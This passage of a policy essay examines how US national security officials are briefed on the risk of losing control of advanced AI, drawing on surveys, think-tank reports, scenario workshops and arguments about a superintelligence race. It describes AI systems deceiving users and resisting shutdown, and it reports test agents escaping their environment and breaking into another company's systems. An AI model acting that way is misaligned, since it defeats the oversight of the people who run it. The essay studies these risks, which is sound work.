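TIME reports that the bureau wanted the study to help decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. The State Department did not answer TIME's question about the outcome and does not appear to have announced one since.

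The bureau did spend more on AI. *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, a U.S. Department of State notice with a deadline of 31 May 2024, offered $2 million for work on a problem that Gladstone had stressed. Another of the department's notices, *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, offered $4 million, with a deadline that November. These models work with the structure of molecules, so they could be useful to someone designing a chemical or biological weapon. A Future of Life Institute profile of the bureau also says that it researched AI's potential impact on weapons of mass destruction. The bureau was therefore treating AI as part of its job, at least where AI affected the weapons it already worked on, but neither notice is evidence that it took on loss of control.

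We cannot credit this to Gladstone alone, because the State Department ordered another study of AI in October 2022, the same month as the tender. It asked its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, how AI and related technologies would affect arms control, nonproliferation and verification (checking that countries keep their agreements). The board's 68-page report is dated October 2023 and came out on 16 November. According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023), the board thought that AI could help the United States detect and deter hostile nuclear programmes, but would probably make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop. Either study could have led to the $4 million notice, or the notice could have been unrelated to both.

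The board's report was easier for the department to use because it addressed how AI would change work the department already did. An official responsible for chemical weapons could read the relevant pages and adjust a programme. Gladstone's study was meant to help decide whether the bureau should have a new responsibility, but it set out a plan for the whole government.

A commissioned report also gives an office a way to respond to a warning without deciding anything. The office can truthfully say that it is studying the matter, and once the contractor delivers the document, both have done what they agreed to do. The arrangement does not oblige any official to accept or reject the recommendations by a certain date. A briefer who is offered a study could reasonably ask who will make the decision afterwards, when, and with what money. A study can still have some effect without a formal decision.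 Gladstone's workshops brought officials from several departments together to discuss AI, and some of them may have used what they learned in other work.

### What happened to the authors and the bureau

Beall left Gladstone and, on the day the report became public, launched a political action committee, which raises money to influence elections. It aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024, but Congress passed no law of the kind Gladstone had proposed. The Harrises kept briefing officials and wrote a policy guide for Congress. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the work had become harder since ChatGPT because opinion had polarised between companies lobbying for light regulation and campaigners demanding a complete stop, which he considered unrealistic.

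Gladstone also found a customer with a more conventional need, flight testing, for which the responsible office was already clear. Federal Compass' *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence* records an Air Force contract with the firm from June 2025, worth up to $5 million, twenty times the State Department award. The Air Force had committed only about $570,000 of this at the time of the listing.

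The nonproliferation bureau no longer exists under that name. It merged with the arms control bureau in July 2025, after Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the plan that April. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reports that current and former officials expected arms control and nonproliferation to get less senior attention after the merger, and feared that the department would lose expertise through cuts and retirements. The department had already reorganized these bureaus four times since the late 1990s. Some of the AI work survived, since the merged bureau readvertised the $4 million programme on molecular models under the same title, with a deadline of July 2026.

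Leadership on AI threats went instead to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which has five offices, including one for disruptive technology (Security Today, *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*, 2026). In March 2026 DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for both bureaus, told senators that the department had previously failed to anticipate or respond to how adversaries could weaponise new technology. The testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026), does not mention that the department had commissioned a study of weaponised AI more than three years earlier. Officials presenting a new bureau have an obvious reason to call the old arrangement inadequate, but the omission suggests that Gladstone's report had little influence on the people now in charge.

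DiNanno describes the new bureau's AI work almost entirely in terms of adversaries and malicious use. A briefer worried about a foreign government's AI weapons would now know which office to approach. But loss of control can happen without an adversary, and the State Department might still tell a briefer who brought that warning that it belongs to somebody else, perhaps CAISI or the White House task force.

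## What security officials already believe

Briefers' accounts can't settle whether the officials who refer them elsewhere really agree with the warning. A confidential survey is a better way to find out, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran one in 2026.

IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put together more than 70 questions, with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, and offered each respondent $150. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest online. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of that group, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in an intelligence agency. The published results do not separate serving officials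 from former ones.

The survey used a convenience sample, which IST recruited through its professional networks and participants' suggestions. Most participants (93%) had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the results describe officials who know the subject rather than officials in general. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. At the launch, its staff member Hamza Chaudhry called for detailed talks with China about AI, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

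### How likely they think a disaster is

The median forecast for AGI was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. The median for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty respondents thought AI would never reach it.

| Event | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33%; middle half from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents gave at least 10% |
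| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | By 2050 | 40% of respondents gave at least 5%; 26% gave at least 10% |
| AI causes human extinction | Within 50 years | Most respondents gave less than 1% |

Respondents' estimates varied widely around the median of 33%. A quarter put the chance of losing control at 15% or lower, and another quarter put it at 75% or higher.

Respondents were much less worried about mass death than about loss of control, even though the question about mass death covered a longer period. If the same people answered both questions, at least six in ten gave a 10% or higher chance to loss of control but not to a catastrophe. They may think that people would regain control before many died, or they may have had a milder loss of control in mind. In the optional written answers, several described a slow erosion of oversight, in which staff forget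 how to do the work they have handed over to machines. The full report describes loss of control as AI operating outside human control, while a summary page by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adds that there would be no way to regain it. A 33% estimate would reflect far more alarm under the second description.

The respondents were also less worried about extinction than many of the machine-learning researchers in the survey that Bengio cites. The questions differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a briefer who assumes that officials share the researchers' fears will probably be wrong.

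IST also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, 26% would accept 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. Only 56 people both estimated the risk and named a limit. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put it in the same range and 39% put it lower.

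IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that a majority of national security experts see the risk as at or above their tolerance. That majority is 61% of 56 people, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. About 25 people put the risk clearly above their tolerance, which is striking given their background but a much smaller claim than the press release's.

IST's staff have overstated the loss-of-control result as well. Mauro reports that at the launch Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but their median estimate of the probability was 33%. The summary page misreports that figure as the share of respondents who expect it to happen. A briefer who repeats either version to an official who has read the full report will lose credibility.

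### Misuse still ranks first

When respondents chose the three greatest AI threats to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next at 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual handover of human agency to AI tied at 39%. The handover is the closest of the four to loss of control, though it would happen slowly rather than through a sudden escape.

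Of the 25 specialists who answered the optional section on chemical and biological weapons, 33% thought AI was already making biological weapons meaningfully easier to develop, and 37% expected this within two or three years. The leading worry about military AI was that machines would speed up operations beyond what commanders could follow, and 62% put this in their top three.

A minority of respondents rejected the whole framing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no count, because these views came from the written answers. One respondent did not think AGI and superintelligence were "useful constructs to inform policy". Others suspected companies of defining the terms to attract investment, or thought officials could improve the country's defences without taking a view on whether AGI was coming. This last point is reasonable for much of what agencies do. For example, a department can decide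 whether a targeting system is reliable without forecasting superintelligence. A briefer who opens with a date for superintelligence may lose these listeners, but they could still support independent testing, since doubts about what AI can do are also a reason to test it.

### Views on international measures

In the survey's policy chapter, 61% of respondents said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10% said it should not, and 17% were unsure. Fourteen people chose "other", and most of them supported the idea with conditions. Some doubted that governments could enforce such an agreement, and some wanted non-binding norms first.

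Respondents had less faith that international action would prevent a catastrophe. IST had them rate six kinds of protection against catastrophic AI risk, and international coordination came last. Only 44% considered it effective, compared with at least 74% for testing and evaluating models. Many respondents apparently wanted an agreement but doubted that it would work. They may also have imagined the kind of weak declaration that governments usually sign, rather than a treaty with inspections.

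None of the published results concerns a halt to AI development. The closest is that only 10% chose highly autonomous general-purpose AI as the kind of system developers should prioritise. MIRI and ControlAI want to stop roughly this kind of AI, but preferring that developers prioritise other systems is a much weaker position than supporting a ban. On the choice between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

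The current administration takes a harder line than this sample. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the administration regards slowing down as a threat in itself, because China would not pause. An official can hold that view and still think the danger from AI is real, so a briefer who encounters this view may need evidence about China more than further evidence about AI.

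### How far selection could matter

Fewer than a third of the 350 people IST invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually worried. If all 111 respondents answered the loss-of-control question, the 87% who gave a chance of 10% or more were about 97 people. The share among everyone invited would then be about 28% if all the non-respondents would have given a chance below 10%, and 96% if they all would have given 10% or more.

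The true figure is very unlikely to be at either of these bounds. The lower bound could be slightly too high, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues base each percentage on the people who answered that question and do not say how many answered this one. If some people skipped it, fewer than 97 gave an answer of 10% or more. The bounds also do not apply to American officials as a whole, because IST chose whom to invite.

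The written answers hint at the direction of the error. Respondents largely agreed that the national security community underestimates how fast AI is progressing. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. People who say this about their colleagues are probably more worried than their colleagues are.

Events since the survey may have had the opposite effect. IST stopped collecting answers on 15 July. Six days later, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Officials who had considered loss of control theoretical may have revised their estimates, but only a repeat of the survey could show by how much.

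### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) ran its own survey from 30 April to 16 June 2026, with funding from a different source, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports 362 responses, 237 of them complete. CFR invited its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes. Only 12% of the respondents who stated their sector worked mainly in national government, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older. Respondents were more often advisers to officials or former officials than current officials.

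Brandt and Segal asked who will hold power over AI in 2035 and under what rules, so their results can't be used to check IST's probabilities of disaster. The results do support IST's picture of unprepared institutions. More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, and only 5% believed that domestic institutions were keeping up with AI. Respondents thought a binding agreement among many countries would most likely start with a deal between the United States and China.

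More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, call an accident the most likely trigger for change. The answers don't fully support that claim, because respondents judged what an accident would do if it happened, and a similar share thought a binding treaty would have the same effect. Still, a briefer should expect to meet people who believe nothing will change until something goes wrong. With them, it may be more productive to discuss what the government would wish it had prepared before an accident.

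### How well officials judge probabilities

Officials are not good at estimating, which makes their estimates less useful. Friedman tested this in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) by surveying 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College, which made the survey part of their courses. In most classes, over 90% took part, so selection bias is much less of a problem than in IST's survey.

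Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials made 63,130 judgements in total. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

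Friedman scored each person by squaring the gap between each stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one) and averaging the results. Lower scores are better, and someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they rated as likelier were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Being less certain about every statement would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

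They also tended to overestimate the chance that the statement they were shown was true. For 280 questions, Friedman showed half the group one version and the other half its opposite, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, or the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. IST's figure of 33% may be too high for the same reason, because IST asked only for the chance that AI would operate outside human control. Asking half the sample for the chance that AI would stay under control would have shown how much the wording mattered.

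Friedman's results come from quick answers to a questionnaire, and officials take more care over real decisions. Friedman also reviews studies of actual intelligence forecasts, which show more mixed results. Canadian analysts were too cautious across 1,514 forecasts, while 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and later improved.

Correcting the AI estimates with Friedman's numbers would be a mistake. He advises officials who think something is unlikely to treat the chance as closer to 40% than 10%. That makes sense for the kind of statements he tested, since many were true, but applied to human extinction it would turn almost any doubt into nearly even odds. The more modest lesson is that an official's confidence is poor evidence in either direction, whether the official put loss of control at 75% or higher, or extinction below 1%.

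The bias is at least partly correctable. Friedman showed a random group of officials how overconfident earlier participants had been. They spent an average of two minutes reading this and scored 0.274 (lower is better), against 0.291 for the others. He could test them only once, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasts.

### Belief without a procedure

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents saw no process for acting on a warning sign of loss of control. This finding comes from optional written answers and has no percentage attached, so it is weaker than the report's summary suggests. Several multiple-choice results are consistent with it. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents chose the speed of response and 48% chose laws and regulations. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section, none was highly confident that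 operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace. Just under half said that regaining control would depend entirely on how the system was set up.

Testing has a similar gap. Respondents complained that the government cannot independently check companies' claims, which the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive picked out as one of the most important findings. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had already concluded that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was trying to catch up. An official who believes a warning sign is possible may therefore still depend on the company that built the system to report it.

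An official who already gives loss of control a one-in-three chance has little need for another argument that it could happen. A briefing is more useful if it covers which signs would count as a warning, who would receive the report, and what that person could order without new legal powers. Intelligence agencies have a method for identifying signs, called indications and warning, in which analysts list the signs of a threat in advance and watch for them. But respondents split evenly, 39% to 39%, on whether reliable signs would appear before human-level AI, so a plan also has to work if the emergency comes without warning.

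Friedman's findings strengthen the case for settling these things early, since officials under time pressure have to rely on the intuitions he found so unreliable. They also suggest that a plan should make officials compare explanations before acting. In 2002, American analysts concentrated on whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for nuclear centrifuges, when the tubes were for conventional rockets. In a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, a group that considers only whether China was behind the attack is more likely to decide that it was.

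Briefers still need to persuade officials on some points. Most respondents did not accept that AI is likely to kill millions, so a briefer whose proposal depends on that claim has to explain how a system outside human control would come to do so. A briefer who wants a treaty has to show how it could be enforced, because even sympathetic officials have doubts about enforcement. The many officials who have never worked on AI may not believe any of the claims about its risks yet, but they need less convincing to support a contingency plan than a treaty. An official can see why an office should have a plan whether they put the chance of losing control at 15% or 75%.

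## What officials are told and how the framing can backfire

Some briefing material is public, including MIRI's text, a booklet by the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, and the report of a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted. The three differ considerably on what the danger is and what to do about it.

### Three versions of the warning

The shortest briefing, MIRI's, is about two pages long and opens with its conclusion that building superintelligence would by default result in human extinction. MIRI argues that an AI capable of long, complicated tasks will generally tend to get round obstacles to its goals, and that a superintelligence would try to take control of all available resources, leaving people no way to survive, unless developers had managed to give it the right goals. MIRI also rejects the usual remedies, because it considers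 plans to supervise strong AIs with weaker ones unsound and doubts that the people running a crash research programme could tell a correct solution from a wrong one.

The text describes no experiments or incidents and links to other pages for further support. Its nearest thing to outside evidence is an admission by OpenAI that today's most important methods of steering AI won't work on superhuman systems. It ends with a very large request for a worldwide ban, but the off-switch that MIRI wants in the meantime consists of ordinary government work. Officials would identify the developers, track the chips and require advanced AI work to take place at a limited number of monitored sites. They would then write the plans and set up the chain of command for ordering a stop. MIRI hopes the off-switch will attract wider support than a ban because it would also help with smaller accidents.

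In the Federation of American Scientists' booklet, Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim set out three views of AI, as hype, as a possible route to superintelligence, and as a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions absorb over decades. They do not try to convert readers to any of these views. The three then apply a standard method from security analysis, which breaks a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. In their example, the threat is a hostile group that uses AI to find targets and write attack code faster. The victims are vulnerable because they depend on complex digital systems and their staff fall for tailored messages. The consequences can spread from one breach to other infrastructure, or lead a government in a crisis to misread what has happened.

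The booklet's endnotes cite research, but the main text contains almost no figures. Its recommendations are meant to make sense under all three views. They include better testing, more technical staff in government and a small set of warning indicators, each tied to a decision. The indicators include how long AI can work alone and how much AI research it does. But because the booklet is neutral among the three views, an official can adopt the most comfortable one and carry on as before.

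Reddie and colleagues also list questions for officials to ask anyone who proposes a policy, including what evidence would change that person's mind and whether it will arrive in time to act. These are good questions for MIRI, which expects no clear warning, and for someone who sees AI as a "normal" technology and would expect years of useful evidence.

The Canadian workshop took place in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day on five scenarios for 2030. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, wrote the report, *AI National Security Scenarios*. They had started from how fast AI improves, whether people can control it and how many developers are at the frontier, which gave 30 combinations. The five they picked were:

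- AI progress stalls, but adoption continues
- AI falls just short of AGI and remains mostly controllable
- several rivals have superintelligences that they can control
- one company or country has the only controllable superintelligence
- one or more superintelligences escape control

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme cases because governments neglect them. They considered a controllable superintelligence highly unlikely by 2030, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on one. The scenarios are therefore not evidence of what will happen, and readers are asked only what they would do if it did. The main recommendation is to start preparing now. Participants also raised the idea of preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable, which is close to what MIRI wants. However, the report does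 not necessarily reflect every participant's views, and the Canadian government did not adopt it by co-hosting the event.

### What to lead with

Misuse is the easiest place to start a briefing, since officials already rank it first and have offices that deal with it. But the natural response to misuse is to keep AI away from people who would abuse it, which doesn't help if a system escapes the control of the people authorized to run it. A briefer who starts with misuse has to connect it explicitly to loss of control, or officials will only improve their plans for stopping terrorists.

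A rival's progress gets attention at least as quickly. It also suggests a response, which is to go faster.

ControlAI starts its briefings with the risk of extinction. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and the rest to staff alone. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls that MPs and staffers who saw the campaign's statement beforehand told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians signed it. This is good evidence that the word does not put off every politician, but weaker evidence that it persuades them, because the statement also mentions national security and asks only for regulation.

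*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that opening with extinction risk worked on parliamentarians but argues against it for building public pressure. The essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on officials, but if they react the same way, a briefer can talk about loss of control without distracting them from biological weapons.

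Some of García Martínez's other lessons probably carry over to security agencies. Parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that AI systems can deceive their users or resist shutdown without an engineer having programmed them to do so. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to ask what a person in that position could do about the problem, and she now brings up next steps much earlier. She also advises against changing the message to suit the listener. This is honest advice, and it is also practical in government, because a briefer who stresses Chinese progress at the defence ministry and cooperation with China at the foreign ministry may find that officials from both sit on the same committee.

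Her account of how support grew is less transferable to agencies, because serving intelligence officers can't usually sign public statements. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50 the existing supporters began to introduce colleagues. The success rate seems to have risen too. *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*, her post from May 2025, put it at one in three, and lgonza's later figure was nearly half, though the two may have been counted differently. A briefer working inside agencies would need a private substitute for signatures, such as a senior official willing to recommend the briefing to others.

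### Arguments, demonstrations and exercises

MIRI relies on an argument because an argument can cover things that have not happened yet. But an official can check it only by thinking about it, and may have heard several other confident arguments that week. A demonstration gives the official something to see, but it can show only what current systems do, and the Federation of American Scientists cautions that AI often performs differently in tests than in real conditions. Demonstrations of capability can also backfire. An AI that breaks into networks will alarm the officials who defend them, but officials responsible for attacking networks may want to buy it.

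Exercises let officials discover problems for themselves. In Ottawa, participants who discussed a rogue superintelligence expected events to move faster than any government could decide. They considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation and societal collapse. After considering the emergency options, they put the most weight on avoiding the situation through international agreements. Officials may hold on to this conclusion longer if they reach it themselves than if a campaigner tells them.

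However, the script strongly influenced the result. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote into the scenario that it would most likely be too late to stop a rogue superintelligence once it could outthink humanity. Given that assumption, prevention was almost the only sensible answer. An exercise can test whether a government has a plan but not whether the scenario is plausible, so a briefer who uses one still needs separate evidence for that.

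### Who gives the briefing

A scientist can answer technical questions but may not know what a particular office is allowed to do. A former official knows this and which words will sound familiar, but these may be the words used for foreign adversaries. A company knows its own systems best, but it has a commercial interest and its staff may not be free to speak. One former researcher told Gladstone AI, for *America's Superintelligence Project*, that labs were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

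Technical training may matter less than expected. García Martínez, an economist, reports that colleagues with science backgrounds also do excellent work. She thinks people earn trust by knowing the details and admitting where their expertise ends, and that sounding confident does little because the many lobbyists in the building sound confident too. This is one practitioner's judgement, and there seems to be no published comparison of how security officials respond to different messengers. It is reasonable to guess that a mixed team would work well, with a scientist to explain the evidence and a former official to explain what the office could do.

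### Whether briefings change policy

The best evidence that briefing officials can change policy comes from an experiment on tax collection in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors who were due to attend a convention in 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers. A local presenter described the results of several rigorous studies, took questions and handed out a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned mayors and tax officials to ask whether their towns sent reminders.

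Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. They may have been more open to new ideas, so comparing them directly with the other mayors would have been misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who did not attend. They estimate that attending raised the chance of using reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7% (standard error 5.3 points; 95% confidence interval roughly zero to 21 points). Averaged over all the invited mayors, the gain was about four points.

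The session also had a lasting effect on beliefs. Tax officials in the towns whose mayors attended had a more accurate idea of how well the letters work, even though the invitations had gone to the mayors. This is encouraging for anyone who briefs a senior official and hopes the information will reach the staff. But in a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, about a quarter did not change their beliefs at all when they learned a study's results.

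Reminder letters are an unusually easy policy to promote because they are cheap and uncontroversial, a mayor can order them, and researchers had already tested them in randomised trials. A briefer on loss of control has no such trials to present, and no single official can order a treaty. Hjort and colleagues note that a trusted organisation backed the session, and that a recommendation without any research might have worked just as well. Their result is most relevant to small requests, such as naming someone to receive warnings from AI companies. It gives little reason to expect that a 45-minute briefing will lead a government to halt AI development.

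### How a warning can speed up the race

A briefing could also push policy in the wrong direction. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call the general process securitisation. Someone presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, and so claims the right to take emergency measures outside normal politics. The move succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim.

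The choice of emergency measure depends largely on whose survival officials think is at stake. A threat to humanity might lead them to seek a joint halt, while a threat to the nation might lead them to start a crash programme to build superintelligence first. Briefers such as MIRI, which calls superintelligence "a global suicide bomb" rather than a national weapon, try to rule out the second reading. This works only if officials accept both that superintelligence would be extraordinarily powerful and that nobody could control it, because the briefing gives anyone who accepts only the first claim a reason to race.

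Several people have reached that conclusion. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay arguing that superintelligence could well arrive before 2030. He thought it would give its owners a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and wanted a coalition of democracies to build it first. He expected that alarming demonstrations or accidents would eventually make the national security agencies take superintelligence seriously, after which even nationalising the research would seem reasonable. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI.

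Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* cited both in April 2025. For the report, Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year working out how a national project could be run and protected, and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, so a project would need new, secure data centres. They also wanted it linked to operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. They list loss of control among the problems the project would have to solve and accept that superintelligence may be uncontrollable, but they weigh this against "an imperative for speed". They acknowledge that many of their security measures would be useful without a project.

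A year earlier, the same brothers had asked the State Department to support a criminal ban on training AI above a set size. They understood the case about loss of control as well as almost anyone who briefs governments, yet they still planned how America could win. Officials given the same facts will probably not always draw the cautious conclusion either. This example does not show that a briefing has ever caused a government to race. At the end of 2024, even critics of the idea thought it had not yet much influenced American military or industrial policy.

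The Ottawa workshop offers limited evidence of how officials and experts react. When a single superintelligence was under Chinese control, some participants called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and participants identified no benefits. When the United States controlled it, they feared a pre-emptive nuclear strike by an adversary but could also imagine solutions to major global problems. Asked what Canada should do if American politics changed, some suggested hoping to be on America's good side. Participants spoke of a danger that all humanity would want to avoid only in the rogue scenario. They had split into groups, so the contrast may partly reflect who was in each group. Still, which country controlled the superintelligence seems to have mattered a great deal to participants, even though they had been told that the technology was the same.

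Security language can also lead to restraint. In March 2026, British MPs proposed an emergency shutdown amendment that, according to lgonza, was the first proposed British law to treat superintelligence as a national security threat. Britain has little chance of winning a race to superintelligence, which may make restraint more attractive there than in Washington.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is the most detailed reply to the advocates of a national project. It grants their assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. It argues that under these assumptions, a race would be extremely dangerous for the state that started it.

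A decisive advantage over a nuclear power means being able to defeat its nuclear deterrent. China or Russia would therefore see an American project to gain such an advantage as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The attacker could use only cyber operations or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war.

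Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways round this. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but data centres of the necessary size are hard to conceal. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, which would require a very close race and leave the United States no spare time for safety work.

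Espionage is another problem for the project, because a rival that steals the research would eliminate the American lead, but one that can't steal it would be more tempted to attack. The Harrises want to keep Chinese spies out of the labs, which would protect the lead but, by this reasoning, could also increase the danger of war.

Even if the project survived all this and succeeded, an AI that could defeat any military could also defeat the American one, so losing control of it would threaten national survival. Losing control would also be more likely than in a slower programme. To outclass every rival, the AI would have to improve very suddenly, leaving little time to check whether existing control methods still worked. Competition would also draw staff and money away from developing better methods.

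Even if the system stays under human control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies. A coup would become much easier, and the country might lose the democracy it had entered the race to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a well-informed state would prefer restraint if it could trust its rivals to show restraint too. They acknowledge that fear of extinction alone will not produce this preference. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. A government that considers both outcomes equally fatal will go ahead, even though it knows it might destroy humanity. Convincing such a government that the risk of losing control is 10% would not change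 its decision, but convincing it that the chance of China going ahead is below 10% would.

The argument is weak where it predicts war. States have sometimes let a rival acquire a fearsome weapon rather than fight to prevent it, as the United States did with the first Soviet atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman can answer that superintelligence would be far more threatening than one more nuclear arsenal, but that answer depends on how frightened leaders would be, and they may not believe the forecasts until the project is nearly finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. This claim does not require any state to attack a data centre because of a forecast.

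An official could also reject the premise that AI will provide a decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep up, and the arguments against racing and for an emergency project both become much weaker. Because both arguments depend on the premise, a briefer who uses it to get attention should explain its consequences in the same meeting.

### Secrecy

Some of what briefers know should stay secret. A description of how an AI helped design a pathogen might help someone else make one, and details of a weakness in encryption could help attackers until engineers fix it. Classified briefings also let officials discuss intelligence on foreign laboratories, which they could not do with a campaigner who lacks a clearance.

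Secrecy also removes the people who might object. *America's Superintelligence Project* says a key objective of a national project must be to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilise the world. The public version blacks out the descriptions of these capabilities and their intended uses. Outside experts therefore can't judge whether they would calm a rival or provoke an attack, although much of the case for the project depends on the answer. Officials with access to the full text may hear from nobody who disagrees with it.

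Katzke and Futerman also argue that doing the project quickly and in secret shuts out public input, which makes the result less likely to answer to voters. Secrecy also does nothing to reassure other countries. Restraint depends on each government knowing that its rival understands the danger, and Beijing can't learn that from a classified warning to the American president. The participants in Ottawa went further and imagined a country that pretends to destroy its superintelligence but keeps using it underground.

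The workshop suggests a compromise. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, and the organisers then published the scenarios and a summary of the discussion for others to criticise. Briefers could similarly publish their general argument and recommendations, and keep only the technical details and intelligence for closed briefings. Officials should ask any briefer who is unwilling to make the main argument in public to explain why.

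### Whether keeping quiet would help

The usual argument for briefing security agencies despite fears of a race is that the agencies will act on AI anyway, and that if cautious briefers stay away, officials will hear only from those who want to go faster. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises did not need anyone's permission to make their case. García Martínez makes a similar argument about legislators, and quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Not all of them lobbied on AI, and the figure doesn't cover meetings with intelligence officers, but it suggests that legislators would still hear from AI companies if campaign groups kept quiet.

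The reply's central point is convincing. Officials have already heard that AI could decide the balance of power, and a cautious briefer can't undo that by refusing to meet them. "Only" is an exaggeration, though. Many of the practitioners IST surveyed wanted arms control agreements and leaned towards safety over speed, so officials can hear doubts about racing from their own colleagues.

The reply does not justify every kind of briefing. A talk that opens with China's progress and mentions loss of control near the end adds to the case for racing, whatever the speaker intended. A cautious briefer is most useful explaining how an American project could fail even if it finished first, and what evidence would show that China was prepared to hold back, because other briefers have the least to say on these subjects.

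## What agencies have done once warned

In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AI more capable than any that existed. The defence act for 2026 gave the secretary of defence until 1 April to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to artificial general intelligence, study what rivals such as China are doing, and propose a policy for adopting and controlling such systems. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

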